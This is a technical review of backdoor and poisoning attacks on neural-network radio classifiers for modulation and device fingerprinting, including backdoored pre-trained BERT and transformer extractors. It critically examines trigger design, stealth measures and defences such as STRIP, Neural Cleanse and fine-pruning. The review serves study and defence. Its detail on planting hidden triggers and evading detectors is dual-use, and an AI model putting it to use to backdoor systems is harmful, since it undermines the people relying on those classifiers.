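The method starts from a pre-trained network. Write φ(x) for the values that the network computes from an input x before its final decision, x_s for an 8PSK recording, x_b for a BPSK recording and t for the trigger, a short random pattern placed somewhere in the recording. The attacker looks for a perturbation p that minimises

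‖φ(x_s + t) − φ(x_b + p)‖²

while no value of p exceeds a small limit. Huang and colleagues start with a set of 8PSK recordings that contain the trigger and pair each with a BPSK recording. They then adjust p over many steps until the network's internal values for the two nearly match. The recording x_b + p goes into the training set. It never contains t, but the network learns to assign the region of its feature space where x_s + t lies to BPSK.

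For each noise level, Huang and colleagues trained on 250 recordings of 8PSK, 150 clean recordings of BPSK and 100 poisoned ones. When the trigger took up 40 of a recording's 128 samples, the ASR over 200 test recordings was close to 100 per cent at every noise level. Shorter triggers worked less well. Errors on clean signals were rare when the signal-to-noise ratio was above −5 dB.

Huang and colleagues did not run the triggered 8PSK recordings through a two-class network trained without poison, which is an important control. A random pattern over nearly a third of the recording might push such a network towards BPSK by itself, and the attack would then be partly an adversarial perturbation. They give no figure for the power of the trigger, so a reader cannot judge how likely this is. They also add the trigger directly to the recording and assume that the channel does not affect it. The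 victim's network has the same architecture as the one used to make the poison, so the results do not show whether the poison would work on a different network.

Their evidence that the poison is hidden consists of the untested argument about higher-order statistics and the pair of constellation plots described earlier.

Activation clustering was tested as a countermeasure. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 dB, the examples labelled 8PSK formed one cluster and those labelled BPSK formed two, one of which contained only the poisoned examples.

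This defence's success rate, averaged over 20 runs, rose with trigger length. Huang and colleagues note that an attacker usually needs more than 25 samples for a reliable attack, and they conclude that clustering detects any trigger long enough to be useful. This agrees with the general limit on hiding a working trigger, although here the evidence is in the network's features rather than the waveform. They do not give a threshold for deciding that a class has two clusters, or a false alarm rate for clean datasets. A share of poison smaller than their 40 per cent might also be harder to detect.

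### Training the trigger and the network together

Both of those attacks fix the trigger before the victim trains the network. Tang and colleagues instead optimise the two together, which is possible because their attacker runs the training. The combined loss has three parts:

clean loss + α · poison loss + β · size penalty

The clean loss is the usual classification error on clean examples, and the poison loss is the error on triggered examples, with the target class treated as the correct answer. The size penalty is the mean squared difference between each recording and its triggered version, after scaling both to a standard range. The constants α and β set the balance among the three terms.

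In each round, the attacker first changes the trigger to reduce the poison loss and the size penalty, then changes the network's weights to reduce the whole sum. The size penalty does not depend on the weights, so it affects only the trigger update. It makes the trigger weaker but, by Parseval's identity, gives the attacker no reason to prefer one spectral shape to another.

The trigger begins as Gaussian noise with the same variance as the signal and covers at most 10 per cent of the samples. Tang and colleagues compare placing it on the first samples of the recording, on samples at regular intervals, and on samples at random positions. They expect placement on the first samples to be the least stealthy, because several extreme values may occur in a row, and random placement to be the most stealthy.

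The modulation dataset has 98,304 recordings in 24 schemes, each 1,024 samples long, with noise at a thousandth of the signal's power. The fingerprinting dataset has about 2.5 million recordings, each 128 samples long, from 16 transmitters of the same model, all captured by one receiver two feet away. The modulation task uses a residual network, a deep convolutional network with connections that skip layers, and the fingerprinting task uses a small convolutional network. Each network is trained on four fifths of its dataset and tested on the rest.

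| Labels and placement | Modulation: ASR | Clean accuracy | NMSE | Devices: ASR | Clean accuracy | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed, first samples | 100% | 92.54% | 0.012 | 99.28% | 97.66% | 0.0024 |
| Changed, regular | 100% | 92.12% | 0.011 | 99.55% | 98.56% | 0.0018 |
| Changed, random | 100% | 92.54% | 0.011 | 99.61% | 98.32% | 0.0011 (see below) |
| Unchanged, first samples | 99.54% | 93.48% | 0.091 | 99.80% | 98.08% | 0.069 |
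| Unchanged, regular | 100% | 92.61% | 0.084 | 99.96% | 98.32% | 0.066 |
| Unchanged, random | 100% | 93.40% | 0.087 | 100% | 97.74% | 0.062 |

Without a backdoor, accuracy was 92.50 per cent for classifying modulation and 98.19 per cent for identifying devices. No attack lowered either accuracy by more than about half a percentage point.

The sources conflict on one value in the table. The journal's results table gives an NMSE of 0.011 for random placement in device identification, but according to the article's text, device NMSE stayed below 0.0024. A bar chart in the same article and the 2023 conference paper by Zhao and colleagues both give 0.0011, so the larger value is probably a misprint.

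When the attacker changes the labels, poisoning about 1.4 per cent of the training examples is enough for a high and stable ASR. With unchanged labels, 1.4 per cent is still enough for modulation, but device identification needs 4 per cent. Trigger placement has almost no effect on the ASR. Tang and colleagues attribute this to convolutional networks being poor at capturing order in time. Another possible reason is that joint training lets the network adapt to whichever positions the attacker chooses.

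The low NMSE comes mostly from the size penalty. The conference paper reports values of 0.8 to 0.9 for modulation and 1.6 to 1.8 for devices without the penalty, and the attack succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time with or without it. The initial noise has the same variance as the signal and covers a tenth of the samples, so its NMSE is about 0.1. Optimising only for success therefore unnecessarily raised the modulation trigger's NMSE to eight or nine times that of the initial noise.

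### The clean-label variant

When the labels stay unchanged, the attacker cannot simply train the network to associate triggered examples with the target class, so Tang and colleagues replace the poison loss with its reciprocal, 1 / (error on the true label). Reducing this value makes the network less likely to give a triggered example its true label.

As printed, this objective does not include the target class. It rewards any wrong answer equally, and the published algorithm does not take a target label as an input. Tang and colleagues nevertheless report that the network assigned nearly all triggered signals to the chosen class, for three randomly selected targets. The description must be missing a step that steers the network towards that class, so the clean-label results are harder to assess than the others.

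The variant also adds a second, very weak perturbation to the poisoned examples. The attacker trains it to make the network's output as uncertain as possible, so that the natural features of the class compete less with the trigger. In modulation classification, this perturbation reportedly reduced the trigger's NMSE from about 2.0 to 0.7 without the size penalty. The size penalty alone gave about 0.3, and the two together gave at most 0.091.

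The perturbation's large effect is surprising, because its stated limit caps its power at a millionth of the signal's, which is a thousandth of the noise power in the modulation recordings. Tang and colleagues do not explain how such a small change could obscure the features of a class.

They describe the work as the first clean-label backdoor for radio signals, but the hidden backdoor of 2023 also left labels unchanged, without control of the victim's training.

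### What the stealth results measure

Tang and colleagues base their claim of stealth mainly on NMSE, which, as noted earlier, understates the strength of short triggers. If a change with an NMSE of 0.012 falls on only 10 per cent of the samples, its power there is about 12 per cent of the signal's average power, and its amplitude about 35 per cent of the signal's.

That is a large change at the noise level of these recordings, because the trigger has 120 times the power of the noise on the samples it alters. On a signal with a steady amplitude, noise alone would make the amplitude fluctuate by about 2 per cent, while the trigger would make it fluctuate by about 25 per cent. Neighbouring points in 32PSK are only 20 per cent of the amplitude apart, so the trigger could often move a sample closer to the wrong point. Filtering in the receiver would reduce these effects, and signals whose amplitude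 varies naturally would conceal them better, but the modulation trigger is still far from invisible in the waveform.

For device identification, the same calculation puts the trigger's power at 0.011 to 0.024 times the signal's power on the altered samples when the attack changes the labels. Clean-label triggers are much stronger, at 0.84 to 0.91 for modulation and 0.62 to 0.69 for devices. Leaving the labels unchanged hides the attack from someone who checks them, but the stronger trigger makes the signal easier to recognise as abnormal.

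The label-changing attack may be visible without any signal processing. Each modulation class starts with 4,096 recordings, of which about 3,277 go into training. Poisoning 10 per cent of the training set and relabelling those examples as one class would add about 7,860 recordings to that class. It would then be 3.4 times its normal size, and an auditor who counted labels would notice. At a poisoning rate of 1.4 per cent, the class would still be about a third larger than normal.

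Tang and colleagues also tested two defences that use the network, Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index below the usual detection threshold of 2 for every label-changing attack, and they report that the clean-label attacks also went undetected. STRIP gave similar entropy distributions for the clean and backdoored models. They show these distributions for the regular placement in modulation classification and say the other cases were similar.

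These results may have causes other than good concealment. STRIP mixes in a signal with about eight times the power of the modulation trigger on the altered samples. The trigger could therefore pass the test because it stops working under interference, in which case another transmission on the same channel would disable it. Neural Cleanse may be poorly suited to this kind of trigger because it searches for a patch that replaces part of the input, while this trigger adds to the input at scattered positions.

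Tang and colleagues did not test their own trigger or the rotation trigger against the outlier detectors that motivated their design. They also report no spectrum, spectrogram or other measure of how their trigger's energy is spread over frequency.

### Triggers for pre-trained fingerprinting models

In the attack that Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, the backdoor arrives inside a feature extractor that the victim downloads. The victim's own training data contains no poisoned samples, so clustering or averaging that data cannot reveal the attack. The evidence is in the downloaded model and, once the attack begins, in the incoming signals.

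The attacker retrains the extractor on unlabelled recordings from other devices so that clean recordings still produce the original output and each of eight triggers produces its own preset output. Most of the preset outputs are cosine waves of different frequencies, chosen because they are orthogonal (the elementwise products of any two sum to zero) and so point in very different directions. Zhao and colleagues expect different directions to lead to different classes in whatever classifier the victim adds later.

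The triggers are fixed segments of Gaussian noise, 48 samples long in recordings of 256, and some are sign-reversed copies of others. The reversed copies could help the attacker, because a pattern and its reverse would cancel if a defender averaged recordings that contained each equally often. But a matched filter for one would also find the other if the defender squared the correlation, which removes the sign.

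Zhao and colleagues tested nine combinations of pre-training method and network, five with I/Q samples and four with spectrograms, on three Wi-Fi and two LoRa datasets. They measured how often a triggered input received any wrong label. This "untargeted" success rate ranged from 73 to 99 per cent for I/Q samples and from 86 to 99 per cent for spectrograms.

A model with 65 per cent clean accuracy already mislabels 35 per cent of inputs without a trigger, so that much of the success rate may have nothing to do with the trigger. If a trigger always produces the same class, its success rate on n equally common devices cannot exceed 1 − 1/n, because that class is correct for one of them. This limit is 90 per cent for ten devices and about 94 per cent for the 16 in ORACLE. On Zhao and colleagues' own ten-device dataset, the success rates were 89 to 91 per cent, as one would expect if each trigger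 almost always produced a single class.

The number of different classes the triggers reached varied much more. The eight triggers led to eight different devices in the best cases and only two in the worst. An attacker who wants to disrupt identification would succeed in either case, but one who wants to impersonate a particular device could not rely on these triggers to do so.

This study tested the triggers on clean models, the control missing from the hidden-backdoor experiment. The triggers lowered those models' accuracy by between 0.02 and 5.75 percentage points, so the backdoor training accounts for nearly all of the effect. Retraining usually lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, although two models lost more than five points on ORACLE.

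The evidence on visibility is weaker. Zhao and colleagues report a signal-to-trigger power ratio of 22 to 23 dB. If that figure covers the whole recording, the trigger has about 0.6 per cent of the signal's energy, or roughly 3 per cent of its power on the 48 altered samples. On those samples, it would be weaker than Tang and colleagues' modulation trigger but slightly stronger than their device trigger.

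After Zhao and colleagues added the triggers, the share of recordings that isolation forest flagged changed by anywhere from a 4.7-percentage-point drop to a 6.4-point rise. They treat these changes as insignificant, but a reader would need the original false alarm rate and the number of recordings for ORACLE to judge its 6.4-point rise. In the STRIP test, average entropy barely differed for most models, and the largest decrease was about 0.02.

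The main defence Zhao and colleagues tested was fine-tuning, in which the victim retrains part of the downloaded model on clean data. The attack's success rate fell in only one case, and only slightly, when the victim updated 60 per cent of the parameters in BERT, a relatively small model, with I/Q input. In a separate test, larger models retained more triggers without losing clean accuracy, while small ones began to lose some. Zhao and colleagues did not test fine-pruning, which removes neurons suspected of carrying the backdoor, because it can harm the model's ordinary performance.

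### Generated and transferable triggers

In their 2026 review of related work, Salmi and Bogucka describe several other ways of making triggers for radio classifiers. One group tailors triggers to different radio tasks with a generative adversarial network, in which one network creates patterns and another evaluates them. Another uses gradients to optimise a trigger so that it transfers between modulation classification and fingerprinting. A third makes two random vectors orthogonal and builds separate I and Q patterns from them. In Salmi and Bogucka's simulation, the third kind of attack needed 15 per cent poisoning to reach a 95 per cent ASR, slightly more poisoning than the rotation trigger needed.

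If a trigger transfers between tasks, the attacker needs to know less about the victim's application. Transfer between tasks does not imply transfer between input formats, because a modulation classifier and a fingerprinting network can both take raw I/Q samples.

The review lists five defences from this literature: random rotation of the training data, activation clustering, Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and STRIP. Researchers developed most of these for images. Each alters the training data or examines the network's behaviour, and none looks for unusual energy in the signal's spectrum.

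### From the waveform to the spectrum

An experiment that examines only the waveform can prove that a trigger is visible, but not that it is hidden. A defender who misses the trigger in the samples may still find it in the spectrum, where its energy falls at frequencies determined by the positions and values the attacker chose.

Tang and colleagues' regular placement shows how much this can matter. If the trigger alters every eighth sample of a 1,024-sample recording, the magnitude of its spectrum repeats exactly eight times across the band, whatever values the attacker chooses, because frequencies 128 bins apart are indistinguishable when sampled only at those positions. Each eighth of the band therefore receives an eighth of the trigger's energy. If half of the band normally contains only noise, half of the trigger's energy falls there.

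With an NMSE of 0.011 and noise at 0.001 of the signal's power, the trigger would raise the average power in the quiet half by a factor of 12, or about 11 dB. An engineer would see that on an ordinary spectrum display. Random positions would have a similar effect on average, unless the attacker tuned the values to avoid it.

An attacker who alters consecutive samples has more freedom to shape the trigger's spectrum. A smooth pattern over the first tenth of the recording can keep nearly all of its energy inside the signal's band. At an NMSE of 0.012, it would raise the power in that band by only about 0.5 dB, and only in the part of the spectrogram that covers those samples. If the trigger in those samples were instead noise with equal power at every frequency, the power in the quiet cells of that part would rise by about 21 dB. The placement that Tang and colleagues consider the least stealthy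 could therefore be the best or the worst hidden in a spectrogram at the same NMSE, depending on the trigger's spectrum.

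## Experiments that test triggers in both domains

In the 2024 fingerprinting study mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues compared the time and frequency domains by putting triggers into raw I/Q samples, training some networks on those samples and others on spectrograms computed from them, and running the same detectors in both domains. As before, calculations without a cited source are original to this report.

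### Building a trigger without the victim's model

The attacker has to use the recordings to be poisoned, a tenth of the training set, to work out where the trigger goes in the 256 samples and what values it has.

Zhao and colleagues choose the trigger's position with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method that estimates which parts of an input matter to a network by switching some of them off. The attacker trains a small convolutional network on the poisoned subset as a stand-in for the victim's model, then splits each recording from the target device into eight stretches of 32 samples. The attacker sets random stretches to zero, records how the stand-in's output changes, and fits a Lasso regression (a linear model that pushes unimportant weights to zero). The regression gives each stretch a weight, counting altered copies more heavily the closer they are to the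 original. The attacker averages these weights over the target device's recordings and puts the trigger in the stretch with the highest average.

The values come from an autoencoder, a network that learns to turn a recording into a set of features and then rebuild the recording from them. The attacker trains it on the same subset and averages its features over the target device's recordings. The trigger is

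t = ē ⊙ p

where ē is the average, p is 1 in the chosen stretch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. Zhao and colleagues intend the victim's network to recognise features of the target device in that stretch. However, the autoencoder's only training goal is to rebuild recordings accurately, so nothing pushes it towards the features that distinguish one device from another. The average may mostly reflect what all the devices share, such as the preamble.

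No step of the method uses the spectrum, but confining the trigger to 32 adjacent samples still limits its spectrum. By the bounds given earlier, the trigger must occupy at least 225 of the 256 frequency bins, and no bin can hold more than an eighth of the trigger's energy. With a 64-sample window and a step of 32, the trigger would appear as a faint vertical stripe in one or two of seven spectrogram frames. Zhao and colleagues do not state the window, step or scaling of their STFT, so a reader cannot work out how the stripe would look in their data.

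### Four datasets and four triggers

| Dataset | Protocol | Devices | Recordings | Transmitters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | Wi-Fi | 16 | 128,000 | Software-defined radios of one model |
| CORES | Wi-Fi | 58 | 135,776 | Consumer cards in a grid at a testbed |
| WiSig | Wi-Fi | 130 | 102,945 | Consumer cards |
| Own data | LoRa | 10 | 24,000 | Commercial LoRa modules |

Zhao and colleagues also merged the three Wi-Fi datasets into one, called Combined. Three kinds of network took raw I/Q samples: a three-layer fully connected network, a convolutional network, and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which processes the samples in order and keeps a running memory of them. Only a convolutional network took spectrograms.

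The researchers compared their own trigger, called the feature trigger here, with three others. The patch is the eight-sample trigger described earlier. Spread noise is Gaussian noise that imitates a noisy channel, apparently over the whole recording. Placed noise is Gaussian noise in the part of the recording that LIME picked. The target was always the first device in the dataset.

### Success before and after the STFT

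The two convolutional networks are similar apart from their input layers, so comparing them is the fairest way to see how the STFT affects the attack success rate (ASR). Each cell below gives the ASR in per cent, first with I/Q samples and then with spectrograms.

| Trigger | ORACLE | WiSig | CORES | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.1 → 96.1 | 97.8 → 99.1 | 99.9 → 99.9 | 97.3 → 92.0 |
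| Spread noise | 92.1 → 90.6 | 93.1 → 99.3 | 97.0 → 91.1 | 95.4 → 91.6 |
| Placed noise | 97.5 → 95.9 | 97.4 → 98.6 | 99.7 → 99.5 | 97.3 → 93.5 |
| Feature trigger | 97.9 → 93.8 | 97.8 → 99.2 | 100 → 100 | 97.3 → 93.3 |

The ASR fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and the average change across all 16 was a fall of 1.3 percentage points. Three of the falls on CORES were smaller than a quarter of a point. On WiSig, all four triggers worked better with spectrograms. Zhao and colleagues report falls for every trigger on LoRa, where the feature trigger kept the highest ASR and spread noise had the lowest.

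Their explanation is that the STFT weakens triggers and makes device fingerprints clearer. They didn't test either claim, and their own WiSig results contradict the first. On ORACLE, clean accuracy without an attack was about six points lower with spectrograms, so the fingerprints were no clearer there, yet the ASR still fell.

A much larger gap appears between the GRU and the other networks. Spread noise often failed on the GRU, although it worked on spectrograms.

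| ASR (per cent) | ORACLE | WiSig | CORES | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread noise, GRU on I/Q | 15.7 | 74.7 | 28.9 | 62.0 |
| Spread noise, convolutional on I/Q | 92.1 | 93.1 | 97.0 | 95.4 |
| Spread noise, convolutional on spectrograms | 90.6 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| Placed noise, GRU on I/Q | 97.8 | 96.3 | 99.4 | 98.0 |

The STFT is not the main reason spread noise is effective, although the first and third rows alone might suggest it is. In the second row, the convolutional network learned the same trigger from raw samples. The failure was specific to the GRU, but no GRU was tested on spectrograms, so the results don't show how it would behave with that input.

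Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the GRU's ability to learn long-term dependencies and resist noise. The last row casts doubt on this as a general explanation, because the GRU easily learned noise that occupied one fixed stretch. The spread noise may instead have differed between recordings, leaving the network no pattern to memorise, only a slightly higher noise level to detect. The description of the trigger does not specify whether the attacker reuses one pattern or draws a new one each time. Testing both versions would show whether this variation explains the failure.

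### The price in clean accuracy

On ORACLE, every trigger lowered the clean accuracy of the networks that took I/Q samples. The feature trigger lowered it least in each case, but the convolutional network's accuracy still fell from 93.9 to 87.6 per cent and the fully connected network's from 71.8 to 65.2 per cent. A user who knew what accuracy to expect would have reason to investigate drops this large. The spectrogram network lost only 0.6 points with the same trigger.

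On the other Wi-Fi datasets, the fully connected network became slightly more accurate with the feature trigger in its training data. Zhao and colleagues propose that the trigger's device features helped it classify. But placed noise, which contains no device features, gave similar rises on two of the three datasets. On WiSig, accuracy rose from 93.4 per cent to 93.9 with placed noise and 94.2 with the feature trigger. On CORES, it rose from 99.0 per cent to 99.2 with placed noise and 99.3 with the feature trigger. On Combined, only the feature trigger improved accuracy. The device features are therefore a weak explanation for most of the gain.

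The tables give single values with no ranges from repeated training, so differences of a few tenths of a point may mean nothing.

### Isolation forest in each domain

The isolation forest results are the most direct evidence of how visible the triggers are, because the detector is applied to the recordings rather than the network. The table gives the percentage of triggered examples it flagged in the time domain, then in the time-frequency domain.

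| Dataset | Patch | Spread noise | Placed noise | Feature trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | 29.7 → 14.2 | 35.2 → 16.1 | 22.5 → 6.1 | 16.9 → 4.4 |
| WiSig | 2.3 → 15.8 | 2.8 → 17.6 | 1.2 → 9.0 | 1.0 → 8.4 |
| CORES | 7.5 → 19.2 | 6.2 → 52.5 | 3.3 → 6.0 | 2.1 → 9.4 |
| Combined | 9.3 → 22.0 | 9.2 → 13.7 | 5.7 → 5.6 | 3.8 → 5.7 |
| LoRa | 57.9 → 72.5 | 70.8 → 91.0 | 57.3 → 53.4 | 47.7 → 44.4 |

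On CORES, the detector caught spread noise about eight times as often after the STFT as before it, and the patch about two and a half times as often. Zhao and colleagues conclude that processing can act as a defence by making triggers more visible. The STFT can make existing evidence easier for this detector to find, although it cannot add evidence, as shown earlier.

Only 13 of the 20 anomaly rates rose, although they write that the rates rose for almost all datasets. All four rates fell on ORACLE, two fell on LoRa, and one fell slightly on Combined.

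Their statement that the feature trigger had the lowest detection rates even after the STFT is also not quite right. On CORES, the detector flagged 9.4 per cent of examples with the feature trigger and 6.0 per cent of those with placed noise. If it examined a tenth of the dataset, about 13,600 recordings, chance would move either rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The difference on Combined, 5.67 against 5.55 per cent, is too small to matter. In the time domain, the feature trigger did have the lowest rate on all five datasets.

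These rates should be read alongside the matching false alarm rates. For LoRa, the clean rates given earlier are 44 per cent in the time domain and 28 per cent in the time-frequency domain, and subtracting them changes how the results should be interpreted.

| LoRa trigger | Above the clean rate, time domain | Above the clean rate, time-frequency domain |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 14 points | 45 points |
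| Spread noise | 27 points | 63 points |
| Placed noise | 13 points | 25 points |
| Feature trigger | 4 points | 16 points |

All four triggers became easier to distinguish after the STFT, including the two whose raw rates fell. The feature trigger went from almost indistinguishable to clearly different on average, although the main table seems to show that it became better hidden.

The detector would still perform poorly in practice. If a tenth of the recordings were poisoned, about 11 per cent of its alarms for the feature trigger would be correct in the time domain and about 15 per cent after the STFT, compared with 10 per cent for random picking. Even for spread noise in the time-frequency domain, only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

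The drops on ORACLE are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the time domain, the feature trigger's rate was 16.9 per cent, barely above the 16 per cent for clean recordings. Zhao and colleagues give no clean rate for ORACLE after the STFT. If that rate also dropped sharply, the triggers may have become more visible there too.

The reason spread noise stood out so strongly on CORES is uncertain. Wi-Fi leaves the edges of its channel almost empty, so noise added across the whole spectrum may stand out because it raises the level in those quiet cells. That would fit the theory, but WiSig also contains signals from consumer Wi-Fi cards, and the rate there reached only 17.6 per cent. The patch's result is probably due in part to the larger number of values it changes in a spectrogram. To separate these causes, one could run the detector on the quiet frequencies alone, or on spectrograms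 reduced to the same number of values as the waveform.

### Size and STRIP

Zhao and colleagues also measured the triggers' l-norms. The patch had the largest l2 norm, but spread noise changed the input's norm the most. The feature trigger was the smallest by every norm they used, in both domains and on all datasets.

The feature trigger may have been harder to detect because of its device-like values or because it was weaker than placed noise. Comparing the two triggers at equal energy would distinguish between these explanations, but the experiments don't include that comparison.

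In the STRIP test, which looks for predictions that stay certain when inputs are mixed, four of the study's 40 entropy differences were negative. Zhao and colleagues treat these as possible detections:

- the patch in the time domain, with −0.0053 on ORACLE and −0.0080 on Combined;
- spread noise in the time-frequency domain, with −0.0030 on ORACLE and −0.0536 on Combined.

The same triggers looked safe on the same datasets in the other domain. For example, the patch scored about +0.04 on both datasets with spectrograms. This matches the visual inspection, where the patch was easier to see in the waveform and the noise was easier to see in the spectrogram. However, most of the negative values are so close to zero that this agreement is only suggestive.

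They count a high entropy difference in a trigger's favour. The feature trigger has the highest in the study, +0.2985 on CORES with spectrograms. STRIP flags only low entropy, but a defender could also check for unusually high entropy. If the entropy of clean inputs varies little, this check would detect a trigger that makes the network much less certain under mixing. The averages alone do not show whether the entropy values of clean and triggered inputs overlap.

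### Pruning and fine-pruning

The remaining tests check whether a defender can remove the backdoor without finding any trigger. Pruning deletes neurons that respond little to clean data, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. Zhao and colleagues removed half. Fine-pruning then retrains the network on clean, labelled data. They gave the defender an amount of this data equal to 30 per cent of the training set, and retrained once at the original learning rate (the size of each training step) and once at five times that rate.

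The table gives the feature trigger's ASR on the two convolutional networks, in per cent.

| Dataset and input | No defence | Pruned | Retrained, original rate | Retrained, five times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE, I/Q | 97.9 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 63.8 |
| ORACLE, spectrogram | 93.8 | 87.3 | 89.6 | 29.7 |
| WiSig, I/Q | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 70.7 |
| WiSig, spectrogram | 99.2 | 88.1 | 97.1 | 39.9 |
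| CORES, I/Q | 100 | 100 | 100 | 47.1 |
| CORES, spectrogram | 100 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 7.6 |
| Combined, I/Q | 97.3 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 51.3 |
| Combined, spectrogram | 93.3 | 77.4 | 71.0 | 36.0 |

The defences removed more of the backdoor from the spectrogram network than from the I/Q network on every dataset. Pruning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by less than two points with I/Q samples and by between 6 and 16 points with spectrograms. Retraining at the higher rate lowered it sharply in both. Zhao and colleagues suggest as a probable reason that CORES has more distinctive device features, which would make the backdoor easier to remove, but they do not test this.

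They also say that pruning made no significant difference except for spread noise on the GRU, but their table contains clear counterexamples. On ORACLE, pruning the GRU lowered the ASR of placed noise from 97.8 to 53.7 per cent and that of the patch from 96.9 to 69.9 per cent. On Combined, it lowered the patch's ASR with spectrograms by about 23 points.

At the higher learning rate, the feature trigger survived better than the other triggers. For example, on WiSig with I/Q samples, it kept an ASR of 70.7 per cent on the convolutional network, compared with 39.2 per cent for placed noise and 3.3 per cent for the patch. This is the study's best evidence that the autoencoder's values matter, since placed noise occupies the stretch chosen by the same method, but the evidence is only about robustness, not visibility.

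The Wi-Fi tables do not include clean accuracy after either defence. Removing the backdoor may also make the network worse at recognising some devices, so the stronger defence's effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

The lowest ASR values came after retraining at the higher rate, when the patch, spread noise and placed noise scored 1.7, 1.9 and 1.8 per cent on CORES with spectrograms. These values suggest that Zhao and colleagues count recordings that already came from the target device as successes. An accurate network without a backdoor would then score one in 58, or 1.7 per cent, so the backdoor had probably vanished for these three triggers.

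If the other values use the same count, they are slightly too high. The effect is negligible for values near 100 per cent but noticeable for low ones. For spread noise on the GRU with ORACLE, excluding the target device would lower the ASR from 15.7 per cent to between 10 and 12 per cent.

### What the rival triggers can and cannot show

Placed noise is a partial control for each half of the method. Comparing it with spread noise shows the effect of concentrating noise in one stretch, which was large for the GRU. The trigger's values had only a slight effect on ASR, judging by the comparison between placed noise and the feature trigger. On the spectrogram network, placed noise did better than the feature trigger on ORACLE, at 95.9 against 93.8 per cent.

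Neither comparison tests LIME, because that would require putting the same trigger in a stretch with a low weight. The patch also worked on every Wi-Fi dataset without LIME. The high ASR therefore does not confirm the assumption that the stretch most important to the stand-in is also the most important to the victim's network.

Zhao and colleagues also do not report how a cleanly trained network classifies the triggered recordings. This control matters more than usual here because they designed the trigger to resemble the target device, so even a clean network might misclassify the recordings as that device.

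*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks Against Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a journal version, again uses LIME and an autoencoder, covers two protocols, and tests before and after the STFT. It adds an evaluation under domain shift, where the model is used on recordings made under different conditions from those in training. This matters for fingerprinting because a change in the wireless channel can alter the signal more than the fingerprint does.

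### Fixed noise triggers, tested in both domains in 2025

The group's later attack on pre-trained models used the fixed noise triggers described in the previous section. *Unveiling the Threat* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues), the journal version of that work, adds several tests that compare I/Q samples with spectrograms.

One experiment tests a stronger way to clean the model. The defender retrains a copy of the downloaded model on clean data, then trains the original to imitate that copy, a process called knowledge distillation. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs that still received a wrong label afterwards. All the models in the table were trained with SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same recording. The two network types are a residual network and a transformer, which weighs all parts of the input against each other.

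| Dataset | Residual, I/Q | Residual, spectrogram | Transformer, I/Q | Transformer, spectrogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | 75.2 | 90.9 | 70.1 | 85.9 |
| WiSig | 35.7 | 62.3 | 29.4 | 38.1 |
| CORES | 33.1 | 50.6 | 29.4 | 78.7 |
| NetSTAR (LoRa) | 74.1 | 89.5 | 81.4 | 86.5 |
| Own data (LoRa) | 65.4 | 21.8 | 82.3 | 27.6 |

In eight of the ten pairs, more of the attack survived the defence in the spectrogram model than in the I/Q model. The spectrogram models in those eight pairs were also more accurate on clean inputs after the defence, so ordinary classification errors do not explain the difference. On the group's own data, more of the attack survived in the I/Q models, but these mislabelled 30 and 49 per cent of clean recordings, so ordinary errors account for part of their high attack figures.

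These results are the opposite of the 2024 fine-pruning results, in which the spectrogram network lost more of the backdoor. The studies differ in trigger, network, defence and definition of success, and any of these could explain the difference. Together, the results do not support the idea that networks using one input format are generally easier to clean.

There is less evidence on visibility. Zhao and colleagues don't say which domain they used to measure the change in isolation forest's anomaly rate, but they report STRIP results for each domain separately. Average entropy fell by up to 0.02 with I/Q samples and by no more than 0.0002 with spectrograms. By this measure, the backdoors were harder to detect in the spectrogram models, although the caution about averages applies here too.

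Another test varied the trigger's length but kept its amplitude fixed. Accuracy and the rate of wrong labels stayed stable in both domains, but with spectrograms, the model assigned inputs with shorter triggers to slightly fewer different devices. Zhao and colleagues say this is likely because the STFT makes short triggers less distinct. The tests cannot confirm this explanation because they changed the network along with the domain. The I/Q tests used a BERT model, pre-trained by filling in missing parts of the input, while the spectrogram tests used a SimCLR model.

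They also recorded five LoRa devices at three positions in an office. At the position nearest the receiver, clean accuracy was higher and the attack was less successful for both input formats. They propose that clearer signals reduce the trigger's influence. A simpler explanation is that the network made fewer ordinary mistakes, which lowered the rate of wrong labels.

### A trigger hidden in wavelet components

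All of these triggers begin as values in the waveform. *Wavelet Domain Frequency Steganography Backdoor Attack for Misleading Automatic Modulation Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead embeds the trigger in a representation that covers time and frequency together. Steganography means hiding information inside ordinary-looking data.

The discrete wavelet transform splits a signal into frequency bands while keeping track of when things happen. In its simplest form, the Haar transform, it takes the samples in pairs and computes

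a(n) = (x(2n) + x(2n+1)) / √2, and d(n) = (x(2n) − x(2n+1)) / √2

The sums a(n) contain the slow variation in the signal, and the differences d(n) contain the fast variation. For the samples 3 and 1, the sum is 2.83 and the difference is 1.41 after each is divided by √2, and the energy stays at 10. Repeating the step on the sums splits the lower band again. Changing one coefficient alters a short stretch of the signal across a broad band of frequencies, so the change lasts longer than a click and covers a wider band than a tone.

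The second tool in the attack is singular value decomposition. It writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᴴ + σ₂u₂v₂ᴴ + …

Here u and v are vectors of length one, and H marks the conjugate transpose. A common way to hide data with this decomposition is to change the singular values slightly and leave the vectors alone. If a matrix has singular values of 3 and 1, raising the first to 3.1 adds a change with energy 0.01, or a thousandth of the total. The added pattern is already present in the signal, so the same rule produces a different trigger in every recording.

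Zhang and colleagues describe their trigger as sample-specific in this sense, but that description alone does not show exactly which values they alter. In theory, such a trigger has two advantages: it puts its energy where the signal is already strong, and it may cancel out, as the data do, when a defender averages recordings. It can still change the statistics of the altered coefficients, and a defender who knew the rule could look for that change.

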